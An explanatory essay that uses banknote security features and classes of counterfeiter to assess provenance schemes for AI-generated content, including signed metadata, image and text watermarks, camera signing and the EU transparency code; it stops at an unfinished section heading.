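# Lessons from banknote counterfeiting for the provenance of AI-generated content

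## How banknotes and AI content are marked

Counterfeiting, or making false money to spend as real, is almost as old as money. According to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), an estimated third to half of the currency in circulation during the American Civil War was counterfeit. In the euro area, 14 counterfeits were found in 2025 for every million genuine notes, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). Central banks, the public institutions that issue notes, keep the number down by combining features that are hard to imitate, machines that check for those features, trained cashiers, criminal penalties and periodic redesigns.

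Generative AI has created a related problem for images, video, audio and text. Software can now produce a photograph of an event that never happened or a recording of a sentence nobody spoke, and people often cannot tell. Companies and governments have responded with schemes for recording provenance, meaning where content came from and how it was made or changed. Most of these schemes rely on a mark, which is anything attached to or embedded in a file or banknote that a checker can use to learn about its origin.

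### The path of a note

A €20 note enters circulation through one of the euro area's national central banks, such as Germany's Bundesbank. The ECB oversees these banks but has no cash office of its own, according to the ECB's *Issuance and circulation*. A commercial bank orders the note and loads it into a cash dispenser. A customer withdraws it and spends it in a shop, where a cashier accepts or refuses it, often using only their hands and eyes. The ECB advises the public to "feel, look and tilt".

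The shop then deposits its takings at its bank. The bank, or a cash-handling company, checks whether the note is genuine and in good enough condition to circulate. If it passes, the bank may put it straight back into a dispenser. Otherwise the note goes back to the national central bank, which runs it through its own automated machines before deciding whether to reissue it.

A euro note can therefore circulate several times without a central bank checking it, and private firms do much of the checking. At a conference in December 2013, Yves Timmermans of the National Bank of Belgium said these firms had found over 95 percent of all detected forgeries. Under rules that the ECB adopted in 2010, the firms may use only machines that have passed a test, they must train their staff, and national central banks inspect them on site.

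Dollars follow much the same route. More than 8,400 financial institutions return notes to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which runs every note through a machine that can process 100,000 an hour (Pendered, 2025, *Catching Counterfeit Currency at the Atlanta Fed*). The machine destroys worn notes. The Fed sends suspected counterfeits to the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiters and helps prosecute them. Anyone else who finds a fake must also surrender it and gets nothing in return.

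### Three levels of feature

The checkers along this route look for different things. The ECB created a scale for grading security features, and the rest of the industry adopted it. Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* defines a feature's level by what a checker needs in order to verify it.

People can check level-one features using only their senses. One such feature on the €20 note is the emerald number, a shiny "20" on the front. The Bundesbank's *Security features of the €20 banknote, Europa series* describes how light moves up and down the number and how the number's colour changes from emerald green to deep blue. Ordinary printer ink looks the same colour from every angle.

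People use such features less than one might hope. In 2001 and 2002 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints dollars, interviewed 1,423 people, including bank tellers, cashiers and police. Of the cash handlers, 29 percent had at some time identified a counterfeit, usually because the note "looked suspicious" or "felt suspicious". Interviewees then checked the paper watermark or the security strip to confirm their doubt. The National Research Council, which describes the study, advises some caution about self-reported habits.

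Checking level-two features requires a device, such as a cashier's ultraviolet lamp or the sensor in a sorting machine. Dollar notes, for instance, have stripes of infrared ink parallel to the short edge. A machine that takes the note short end first senses the stripes as an on-off signal. The cheapest readers may sense only these stripes, while the best take ten or more measurements of each note, including measurements of its magnetic ink and its paper's response to ultraviolet light.

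Banknote readers mostly don't check the features that people look at. A typical reader has fixed sensors that scan a narrow band of the note, so it can easily miss a security strip whose position varies by denomination. A forger therefore has to copy largely different features to fool a vending machine than to fool a cashier.

Level-three features are for central banks alone. They are generally rare chemicals or compounds that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify. There is no good public example, because the secrecy is the point. The nearest thing is Pendered's remark that the Federal Reserve's machines examine some dollar features that anyone can see, such as the security thread, and others that the authorities do not disclose. (The scale also has a fourth level, forensic examination by central banks or the police, but that is a laboratory procedure more than a feature.)

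Timmermans explains why central banks keep one of their tests secret. Makers of private sorting machines need to know what to look for, so central banks have to release technical details of the level-two features, and those details leak. A forger could also open a bank account under a false name and feed trial notes into a deposit machine until one was accepted. Nobody had yet produced a euro forgery of that kind when Timmermans spoke. If someone did, private machines might put the fakes back into circulation, but the central bank's own machines would still apply a test that the forger didn't know about.

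The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) concluded that a dedicated counterfeiter could simulate any security feature on any currency in the world and pass the fake notes. Good features still make counterfeiting harder, especially for casual counterfeiters, who print a few notes on equipment they already have at home.

### Five ways to trace AI content

Banknote designers depend on scarce materials, but a digital file has no paper or ink, and anyone can copy it perfectly, including its marks. Designers of provenance schemes have five other methods, which differ considerably in what a checker can learn from them.

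A visible label is a caption, icon or logo that a person can read without any equipment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) by the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, TikTok adds a label automatically when an uploaded file carries a record of having come from an AI tool, and LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on images and videos whose origin record is valid. Of the marks on AI content, the label is most like the emerald number, because the public can see it directly. But it is far easier to imitate, since anyone can type "AI-generated" across a real picture, and anyone can crop a caption off a synthetic one. A viewer who sees only the label also cannot tell what evidence supports it.

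Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits that is stored with the file and protected by a digital signature. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC. Records that follow it are known publicly as Content Credentials. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) describes how they work. The tool that makes or edits an image records facts such as when it did so and which earlier images it used. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the pixels that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the whole record with a secret key. A checker then recomputes the hash and tests the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, neither the picture nor the record has changed since signing. This signature is the tool's,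 so a publisher that wants to put its own name to a picture adds a second one. A signature shows who vouches for the recorded facts, but not whether they are true. *Content Credentials* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with Australian, Canadian and British partners, stresses this limit. The record is also easy to remove. The IPTC calls it "removable by design", because many ordinary programs and websites have legitimate reasons to discard metadata.

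A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that software can read and that is meant to survive ordinary editing. In an image, it consists of slight changes to the pixels that people do not notice. TrustMark, an open-source watermark that Collomosse and Parsons describe, uses 28 of every 100 bits to correct up to four wrong ones. The remaining 72 bits allow 2^72 different identifiers, nearly five sextillion. Because 72 bits can number images but are far too few to store their history, the identifier serves as a key to a fuller record in a database. Finding the watermark shows that somebody applied this particular scheme to the file or copied its signal into it. Finding none is less informative, because the file may never have had a watermark or may have lost it. Collomosse and Parsons assume that a determined attacker can manage both removal, which makes marked content pass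 as unmarked, and forgery, which puts a false mark on content that should not carry it.

A fingerprint is a compact description of a file's content. A company computes it without changing the file and keeps it in a database to match against later copies. Similar pictures get similar fingerprints, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely when a picture is resized. Adobe computes fingerprints for many millions of images a day from Firefly, its image generator. To trace a picture, its system first finds the closest fingerprints on file, and a second neural network then compares each candidate with the picture to weed out false matches. A provider log works similarly, but a single AI company records what its model produced and checks suspect files against that record. Both methods keep their records outside the file, so an attacker has nothing to strip from it. But the checker needs access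 to the database, matches are inexact, and a picture without a match may have come from someone else's model. Looking up every unmarked image on a web page would also be slow and raise privacy concerns.

The last of the five, the forensic classifier, is software that judges from traces in the content whether it is synthetic, without relying on a mark. Its main appeal is that it needs no cooperation from whoever made the content, since people who mean to deceive will rarely label their work. However, it gives only an estimate, not a record of who made the file or when. The NSA and its partners expect to go on needing such detection but call it a cat-and-mouse game, in which each new generator may leave fewer traces or different ones. Even a perfect classifier would miss a lot of misinformation. Collomosse and Parsons cite human rights organisations that attribute most visual misinformation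 to real, unaltered pictures presented as showing something else.

An image file can carry metadata, but text usually loses it when someone copies a paragraph into a message. The NSA document lists text as the kind of content for which Content Credentials are least tested.

### Counterfeit people

Chatbots mostly produce text, and their conversations with people prompted the best-known comparison with money. In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in *The Atlantic* on AI systems that pass for human beings online, which he called counterfeit people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes its main passages. Dennett calls these systems "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and says that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. He argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people can exploit fears and anxieties that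 we find hard to resist. They can talk us into opinions that leave us open to more manipulation, or we may stop paying attention altogether. In his view, reliable ways of exposing them would not fully solve the problem, because having to be constantly on guard would itself erode trust.

Dennett would outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, as the law does with counterfeit banknotes. His technical model is the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many currencies' notes. Colour copiers recognise the pattern and refuse to copy the note. A separate technology, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, guards against counterfeiting with computers and imaging software. Dennett concedes that EURion is not foolproof, but says that defeating it is "not worth the effort, for almost all agents, even governments". He suggests that computer scientists could make similar, nearly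 indelible watermarks for AI output, provided that manufacturers of phones, computers and televisions installed software to interrupt fakes with a warning. He wants "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables the watermark or passes on technology without it, and would hold companies liable for any misuse of their products.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar case that July at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva. He argued that fake people threaten society as fake money threatens the financial system, because if nobody knows who is real, trust collapses, and free societies collapse with it. Governments passed strict laws against fake money long ago, and they have none against fake people only because, until recently, nobody could make them. Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*, reports that Harari suggested 20-year prison sentences,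 which would apply equally to platforms that let fake people in without taking effective countermeasures. In his book *Nexus*, Harari discusses Dennett's proposal by name and answers the free speech objection by arguing that bots have no right to free speech, so banning them violates nobody's rights. He does not object to AI that is clearly identified as AI, and would welcome an AI doctor as long as patients know that it is one.

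Three years after Dennett's essay, Gary Marcus renewed his call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, and pointed to how little it now costs to fake anyone's appearance.

Dennett and Harari worried about machines that pose as people. A provenance scheme for images, video, audio and text covers far more, including a vast amount of synthetic material that deceives nobody. Someone therefore has to decide which content needs a mark and whose deceptions the mark is meant to stop.

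Dennett's watermark would also reverse the practice with money, because it would mark the fakes. A central bank marks its genuine notes, and a note without the features is counterfeit. A counterfeiter of money has to reproduce features that are hard to copy, whereas a counterfeiter of people would only have to remove the watermark or use a tool that never added one. Signing genuine photographs in the camera would be closer to the practice with money, but it works as a test only if people come to distrust unsigned images. The IPTC hopes that they eventually will. The NSA and its partners advise against automatically distrusting content that lacks provenance, because people may leave it out for good reasons such as privacy.

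The rest of the analogy depends on factual assumptions. Dennett assumes that removing a mark is not worthwhile, and that the companies whose tools make and display content will all take part. The second assumption is already doubtful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's marking step. Both writers assume that harsh penalties would reach the people they need to deter. Banknotes also eventually pass through a machine whose owner has a duty to check them, while most online content does not go through any equivalent check. Finally, the comparison assumes that central banks have stayed ahead of counterfeiters, which was not obvious in Canada in the early 2000s or in Britain when the old pound coins were in use.

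## Choose what to mark and whom to guard against

A central bank makes every genuine note, so it can put the same features on all of them, and shops can refuse any note that lacks those features. No single institution makes all photographs, and companies that build image generators or cameras can mark only the images their own products create. A designer therefore has to decide whether to mark synthetic content, genuine content or both, and that decision largely determines which deceivers the scheme can stop.

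### Marking fakes or originals

A deceiver can remove or avoid a mark that identifies synthetic content, such as Dennett's watermark, but has to forge one that identifies genuine content. Forging a digital signature means stealing a secret key or tricking a device that holds one into signing something false.

Removing a mark also does less harm when the mark is on genuine content. If someone strips the signature from a real photograph, its owner loses one way to prove it is real, whereas a synthetic photograph stripped of its watermark can pass as real.

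The people who handle the content also have different interests. Anyone holding a €20 note wants its security features intact, and a news photographer has a similar reason to protect the signature on a photo. Someone who means to deceive with an AI image wants its watermark gone, and honest users have little reason to care either way. The AI company may therefore be the only party that wants the watermark kept, and it no longer controls the file once users have it.

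AI companies can still have a good reason to mark their output if the goal is to identify it as theirs, which is narrower than exposing fakes. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the watermark that Google puts on all its AI-generated images. The paper presents watermarking as responsible disclosure and calls establishing provenance "materially different" from detecting AI-generated content. A SynthID mark identifies an image as Google's, but an image without one could have come from another generator.

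### What a missing mark is worth

Finding a mark is informative under either design, but finding none may tell a checker very little, depending on how many images carry one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are synthetic, that nobody forges a mark, and that checkers never misread one. Before any check, an image picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being synthetic.

Suppose that AI companies watermark their output, and that 60 percent of the synthetic images still have a readable mark when someone checks them. That leaves 80 of the 200 synthetic images without a readable mark, along with all 800 genuine ones. The probability that an image without a readable mark is synthetic is then 80/880, or about 9 percent.

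Now suppose that AI companies mark nothing but cameras sign 90 percent of the genuine images. Only 80 genuine images lack a signature, against all 200 synthetic ones, so an unsigned image is synthetic with probability 200/280, or about 71 percent. If cameras sign only 1 percent, there are 792 unsigned genuine images and the probability is 200/992, about 20 percent. The checker has learned almost nothing. (With both schemes running, at 60 and 90 percent, 160 images would have no mark at all, and half of those would be synthetic.)

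If a share *s* of images is synthetic and cameras sign a share *c* of the genuine ones, an unsigned image is synthetic with probability *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)). Most of the increase in this probability comes as *c* approaches 1. When 20 percent of images are synthetic, signing half the genuine ones raises the probability only to 33 percent, and getting it to 95 percent would take signatures on nearly 99 percent of them.

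Near-total coverage matters even more for money, because counterfeits are so rare. Suppose one genuine euro note in a thousand were printed without its security features. Every million genuine notes would then include 1,000 that looked false. If there were also 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes, as the euro area counted in 2025, and a cashier refused every note without the features, almost 99 percent of the refused notes would be genuine.

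The 9 percent figure for watermarks is also more reassuring than it should be, because the images that lose their marks are not a random sample. Suppose 50 of the 200 synthetic images are deliberate deceptions whose makers removed every mark. The watermark check then detects 120 of the 150 harmless synthetic images and none of the harmful ones. Deliberate deceptions make up 5.7 percent of the 880 unmarked images, compared with 5 percent of all images before the check. An image with no watermark is therefore less likely to be synthetic than it was before the check, but slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake.

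### The argument for signing at the sensor

Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that efforts to mark AI-generated images, video and audio are misdirected, and that cameras and microphones should sign what they capture instead. Marking AI output works only if nearly every company does it, and small countries could attract AI companies by not requiring marks, much as the Bahamas courted cryptocurrency businesses. Developers also train generators to imitate reality as closely as possible, and a watermark does not help with that and at best does not interfere. Kherraz expects that someone will supply tools for making unmarked fakes as long as people want them.

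Real recordings, by contrast, all begin at a physical sensor. In a camera, the sensor turns light into electrical charge, and a converter turns the charge into bits. Kherraz would add a chip right after the converter to sign those bits with a key unique to the device. Manufacturers would need a licence to use the chip, and later edits would go into a C2PA record. Text doesn't come from a sensor, so Kherraz would leave it to watermarking.

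Kherraz's political argument is that governments can regulate camera makers more easily than people who can run an AI model, because camera makers are far fewer and concentrated in fewer places. Kherraz cites Blu-ray as a precedent. Makers of Blu-ray players need a licence to get the keys that decrypt discs, and the licensing body can revoke a compromised key so that new discs will not play on the hacked player. Camera makers might even welcome such a system, because they could still sell proof of authenticity once AI can generate the perfect picture.

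*Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes* draws a less encouraging lesson from DVDs. People extracted their keys just to watch films on the device they preferred, and a foreign government trying to sway an election would have a stronger motive to extract a camera's key. Revoking the key helps only after someone notices the theft, and a forger may need only one convincing picture before then.

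It also matters where in the camera the signing happens. According to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), Leica and Sony cameras send data from the sensor along an internal wire to the main processor, which then signs it. A skilled attacker could swap in a synthetic feed before the data reaches the processor, and the camera would sign that instead, a problem *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls "garbage in, gospel out".

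Apple has since built something close to what Kherraz proposed. Apple (2026) describes Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When a photographer turns it on, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own firmware from altering the pixels, and it signs them immediately after capture. The phone also attaches a cryptographic timestamp from before the shot and one from after it. The signed bundle works like a film negative. If the photographer later needs proof, Apple's servers check the bundle, turn it into a viewable picture and sign that picture with Apple's own key. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, points out that the photographer then has an ordinary photo to edit freely and a reference image that still shows whatever the edits removed.

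The timestamps could expose an old picture that someone passes off as new, which no watermark on AI output can do.

### Objections to signing captures

Apple's system covers two phone models, and only when their owners turn it on. Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, agrees with Kherraz that signing only AI images is pointless, because a deceiver can strip the signature. Goedecke thinks it is realistic for every camera and phone to sign its pictures, but only after many years and more regulation. When Goedecke wrote, Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photos by default, and the share of genuine pictures that were signed was far below the 1 percent in the example. From January 2028, California will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders to offer provenance data, but buyers will be free to leave it off, and the rule won't cover devices already in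 use.

If coverage did rise, the people left out would be worse off. In the 90 percent case, the 280 images that viewers have good reason to doubt include 80 genuine photographs. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that people may grow more sceptical of unsigned content as signed content becomes common, and raises particular concern about citizens who record human rights abuses without access to signing tools. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. It also cites an electoral researcher who used C2PA on an observation mission and feared that warnings about "unknown" origin would make people distrust the material.

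*Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019), a study by the human rights organisation WITNESS, found that the companies and civil society groups that build capture tools wanted to let people add signals of trust without setting a standard that shuts out everyone else. But their intentions will not determine how viewers react. A missing signature becomes useful evidence only when unsigned genuine pictures are rare, which is also when the people who take them are most likely to be disbelieved. Central banks avoid this problem because everyone who receives a genuine note gets the security features with it.

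Kherraz acknowledges that privacy is another serious objection. If each camera signs with its own key, anyone can collect pictures signed with that key from the web and look for clues to the photographer's identity, which could endanger a journalist. If many cameras shared a key instead, its theft would discredit pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys and have it pick one at random for each picture. That makes tracing harder, although pictures signed with the same key could still be linked.

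Apple puts the same signature on every finished reference image, so an outsider cannot tell whether two came from the same phone. It can also revoke a fraudulent image without exposing the photographer. Gregory, who works at WITNESS, considers this separation of trust from identity one of the scheme's main strengths. The drawback is that the scheme depends on one company. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' complaints that the anonymity guarantee relies on Apple's cloud.

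C2PA lets people delete some sensitive data, such as location, from a record. But the World Privacy Forum points out that the list of edits has to stay, along with a note of the deletion. Goedecke is less worried about whistleblowers, who can strip the whole record as they already strip ordinary camera data. He thinks signatures help them on balance, by answering the charge that a picture is AI-generated. But a whistleblower who strips the record to protect the source also removes that proof from the file.

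Finally, a signature from a camera proves only that light reached its sensor. Someone can generate a picture, display it on a screen and photograph the screen, and the camera will sign the result, which Kherraz calls a potential major flaw. Counterfeiters of money have no such shortcut, because copying a note does not transfer its security features to the copy. One remedy would be to record depth data, which should reveal a flat surface. Another would be to train classifiers to recognise screens, prints and loudspeakers, which is easier than recognising all AI content. Gregory says that specialist capture apps have looked for rephotographed screens for some time, but that Apple does not specify whether its fraud checks do.

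### Five classes of counterfeiter

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to exploit them. The National Research Council divides counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and how they pass their notes.

Primitive counterfeiters work by hand, for example pasting new numbers onto a $10 note to make it look like a $100. Attentive cashiers catch these notes easily. Opportunists, whose median age is perhaps 18, print a few notes at a time with home office equipment and spend them in shops, where most of the fakes are soon caught. Petty criminals use the same equipment more systematically. They buy better paper and ink, and swap tricks online for beating the iodine pen, which detects starch in ordinary paper. Professional criminals often have training in printing and distribute large quantities of fakes through criminal networks.

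State-sponsored counterfeiters reproduce the government's processes, and some make their own watermarked paper and specialty inks. The US government suspected that North Korea was involved in their "supernotes", which would fool most cash handlers and even some machines. The Federal Reserve and the Secret Service could still identify these notes.

The council also gives Secret Service figures for the 2005 fiscal year, when about $61 million in counterfeit dollars was passed and later identified. Opportunists and petty criminals made 51 percent of that amount, professionals 40 percent and state-sponsored counterfeiters 9 percent. A feature that defeats only home equipment is therefore well worth having.

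A similar list for AI content might look like this:

| Class | Counterpart for AI content | Watermark on AI output | Signature on genuine captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Puts a false date or caption on a real picture | No use | Can expose a false date, but not most false captions |
| Opportunist | Posts a picture straight from a popular AI app | Works if the app adds it and someone checks | Helps only once unsigned pictures are rare |
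| Petty criminal | Fakes receipts or damage photos and tries removal tools found online | Stops the less persistent | Works if the recipient insists on a signed photo and checks for screens |
| Professional criminal | Runs an open-weight model without marks for large-scale fraud | No use | Forces the criminal to forge a signature or photograph a screen |
| State-sponsored | Builds its own tools and extracts keys from cameras | No use | Raises the cost, but will not reliably stop it |

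Watermarks on AI output thus work mainly against opportunists and some petty criminals. These groups may still account for many fakes, but the banknote figures offer little guidance on how much harm watermarking would prevent. A counterfeiter has to pass many notes to do much damage, whereas one forged video released just before an election could do more harm than thousands of casual fakes.

The classes of attacker are also harder to keep apart for AI-generated content, because a teenager who could never download a professional's offset press can download a removal tool or an unmarked model that a more skilled person built. Young and colleagues say that novices can already remove visible labels easily, and that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best hidden watermarks. They expect nation states to be able to defeat even state-of-the-art signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

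As a last defence against supernotes, central banks use secret features that only their own machines check. Apple has tried something similar. Its servers use an AI model, whose workings it keeps private, to judge whether raw data has the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what Apple expects, it can revoke all of that sensor's pictures. An attacker might still learn about the model by submitting forged raw data and seeing what Apple accepts, much as a forger of euros could feed trial notes into a deposit machine.

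The council's list doesn't include attackers who make genuine notes look fake, because counterfeiters gain nothing by doing so. But an attacker can gain a lot by making a real photograph look fake. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph, makes a trivial change with an AI tool and lets the tool add its mark. The mark is accurate, but a crude checker will report the whole photograph as AI-generated. Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show which part changed, next to a thumbnail of the original.

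Denying the evidence may work just as well. *Don't bring an AI detector to a deepfake fight* observes that a defendant can raise reasonable doubt about a video by saying that AI could have made it, whether or not anyone tampered with it. A watermark scheme does little to help the person who filmed the video respond, since a missing watermark does not prove that it is real. A signature from the camera would help much more. Gregory and colleagues at WITNESS began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake.

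## Combine several kinds of mark

No single mark stops every class of counterfeiter. The same is true of banknote features, so central banks put many of them on each note.

The combination works partly because cashiers, vending machines and central banks check largely different features. The features also come from different materials and stages of production. The paper mill forms the watermark and embeds the security thread while the sheet is still wet, and the printing works adds special inks later. A better printer doesn't help a forger make the paper. A forger who bleaches a genuine $5 note and prints $100 on it has real paper, but its watermark and thread are those of a $5 note.

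Likewise, a second mark on AI content helps only if whatever destroys or forges the first leaves the second intact. Whether it does depends on how each mark works.

### Signed metadata

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest. According to C2PA's technical specification, a program builds one from assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as which tool made it. The program gathers these into a claim and signs the claim on behalf of the signer. The claim includes a hash of each assertion, as a sample on the website imgkey shows. If someone changes the date in an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and changing the claim to match breaks the signature.

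One assertion ties the manifest to the picture by recording a hash of the file's data, excluding the part the manifest occupies. C2PA calls this a hard binding. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) contrasts it with soft bindings, which are fingerprints or watermarks that a checker can use to find the manifest. A soft binding survives resizing and compression, so it can recover a manifest that a website has discarded. But for the same reason, it can't prove that the picture is exactly the one that was signed.

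The signature is only as trustworthy as its certificate, which links the signing key to a name. Young and colleagues explain that a checker tests the signature and the hash, and also confirms that the certificate is valid and on a list of trusted ones. The list matters because anyone can create a certificate with a newspaper's name on it. Since 2025 C2PA has run a programme that certifies products and the authorities that issue certificates. Version 2.3 of the standard also lets a certificate show how secure the signing environment is.

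That security varies a lot. In a data centre, the company running the service controls the software that writes the manifest. The owner of a home computer can usually modify any program on it, and may be able to make a protected key sign false assertions without extracting the key.

When someone edits a signed picture, the editing program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of a newspaper that crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its corners. The new manifest names the original as the parent and lists both edits. It also needs a new hash and signature, since the pixels have changed. For changes that affect only the record, such as deleting an assertion, C2PA provides a simpler "update manifest". An AI-generated video starts its own chain of manifests, with a "created" action and a standard code for media made by a trained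 algorithm.

A checker can follow this chain from the newspaper's website back to the camera if every program along the way preserved it. If one program drops the chain and the next signs the picture, the new manifest can be valid even though the early history is missing.

### Image watermarks

*SynthID-Image* uses two neural networks. After an image generator finishes a picture, an encoder adds a watermark by slightly changing the pixels. A decoder can later score the picture for whether the watermark is present and separately read a hidden message, called the payload. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to outside partners, has a 136-bit payload in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

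Google trains the networks so that the watermark survives editing. The encoder *f* adds a payload *c* to an image *x*, the training software applies a random change *τ*, such as a crop or a colour filter, and the decoder *g* tries to recover the payload. Training aims to make *g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*, *c*))) equal *c* while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*, *c*) below a limit *ε*. A higher limit would allow a sturdier watermark or more bits, but people might notice the watermark.

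Other designs build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality. Google decided against this because each model might then need its own detector. An encoder that works on any finished picture lets Google use the same watermark for all its generators and tell them apart by the payload. The drawback is that Google can't recall pictures already online. It can update the decoder at any time, but the decoder must still recognise the marks of every encoder Google has released.

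The payload is more fragile than the basic signal. If the decoder read each bit correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 136 right only about 25 percent of the time (0.99^136). Error correction, as in TrustMark, helps but leaves less room for the message. SynthID-Image scores the watermark separately from the payload, so a checker may still be able to tell that a damaged picture is Google's when the payload is unreadable.

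To turn the score into a decision, Google compares it with the scores of images known to be marked or unmarked. If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the picture in question, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05 percent, so a checker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1 percent can call the picture marked. A similar comparison with marked images shows whether the score is suspiciously low for a marked one. If the picture could plausibly belong to either group, the system can abstain.

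### Text watermarks

A watermark in text has to go into the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, picks the token through a tournament instead. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine each candidate's score in each round, which is either 0 or 1 and looks random to anyone without the key.

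Suppose that a model has written "The meeting was" and gives "long" a probability of 50 percent, "useful" 30 percent and "dull" 20 percent. A two-round tournament needs four entrants, which the software draws at random according to these probabilities. Say it draws "long", "useful", "dull" and "long" again, and the key produces these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| long | 1 | 0 |
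| useful | 0 | 1 |
| dull | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "long" beats "useful". In the other match, "dull" and "long" tie, and "dull" advances on a coin toss. "Dull" then beats "long" in the second round, so the model writes "dull". With another key, "long" might have won. Averaged over all possible keys, each word wins with exactly its original probability, which is why readers see no difference.

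A checker who has the key can recompute the scores without running the model. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, while marked text should score higher because words with 1s tend to win. In a tournament with one round, if the two entrants are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so the chance that the winner has a 1 is 3/4. If they are the same word, the chance is 1/2. With the probabilities above, the entrants differ 62 percent of the time, so the winner's expected score is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.62, or 0.655.

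Over 200 such words, the checker should find about 131 ones, compared with about 100 in unmarked text, which would reach 131 less than once in 100,000 tries. Over 20 words, it should find about 13 rather than 10, and unmarked text reaches 13 about one time in eight. Predictable wording weakens the evidence further. If one word has a probability of 98 percent, the expected score is about 0.51, so the word gives the checker almost no evidence. Extra rounds add evidence, and Google DeepMind's experiments used 30, but they don't help where the model has no choice of words.

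In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of this watermark. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) lists limitations that follow from the same arithmetic. The mark is weak in short passages, in factual statements and in most code, where changing a word could break the program. If Claude only corrects someone's punctuation, it may make too few changes for the mark to be detected. A translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. Light editing probably won't remove the mark, but a complete rewrite will.

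According to Anthropic, a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The mark doesn't identify the user, and Anthropic's key can't detect another company's watermark.

Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many older models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some of these may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Files such as PNGs and JPEGs get Content Credentials instead. Claude uses two kinds of mark, but they mostly don't back each other up. A copied paragraph has only the watermark, and a screenshot of a PNG doesn't keep the file's credential.

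Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI marked supported images with both C2PA metadata and SynthID. OpenAI also used SynthID on supported audio, but did not yet list text as a supported format.

### What the EU code asks of providers

Anthropic introduced its text watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make AI output detectable. Independent experts drew up the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which sets out one way to do this. The European Commission says that signing is voluntary and that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

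Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text in containers such as PDFs with at least signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The code does not name a metadata standard, but the IPTC says that only C2PA meets the code's description. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Very short text is exempt, but text over 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs a watermark even though detection may be less reliable. Providers may also use a single technique if they can prove to regulators that it performs at least as well as the required combination.

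Fingerprinting and logging are optional. The code suggests that logs may suit text, while fingerprints may be better for audio and pictures, but neither is sufficient without other marks. A provider that keeps such records must limit them to the model's output and give users control over what it stores and for how long. The code does not require providers to keep users' prompts.

Providers must also supply a free detector for every kind of mark they use. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their costs are substantial, but may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. If the public may see the content, they must also have access to the detector, but providers may restrict text watermark detection to verified experts while it remains unreliable. The detector should show which kind of mark produced the result. Providers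 must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, and must supply a signed copy of the result with a hash of the content on request.

A journalist with a picture of unknown origin might still have to try dozens of detectors. Signatories must therefore make the detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can route queries to the right detector through a common interface, build a shared detector, or mark the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use.

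The code requires marks to withstand screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and paraphrasing, as far as is technically feasible, but it sets no numerical threshold. The requirement applies to the layers together, not to each one separately. This makes sense because no metadata survives a screenshot, but it also means that only one of the two required layers can help identify content in a screenshot.

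### How much an extra layer adds

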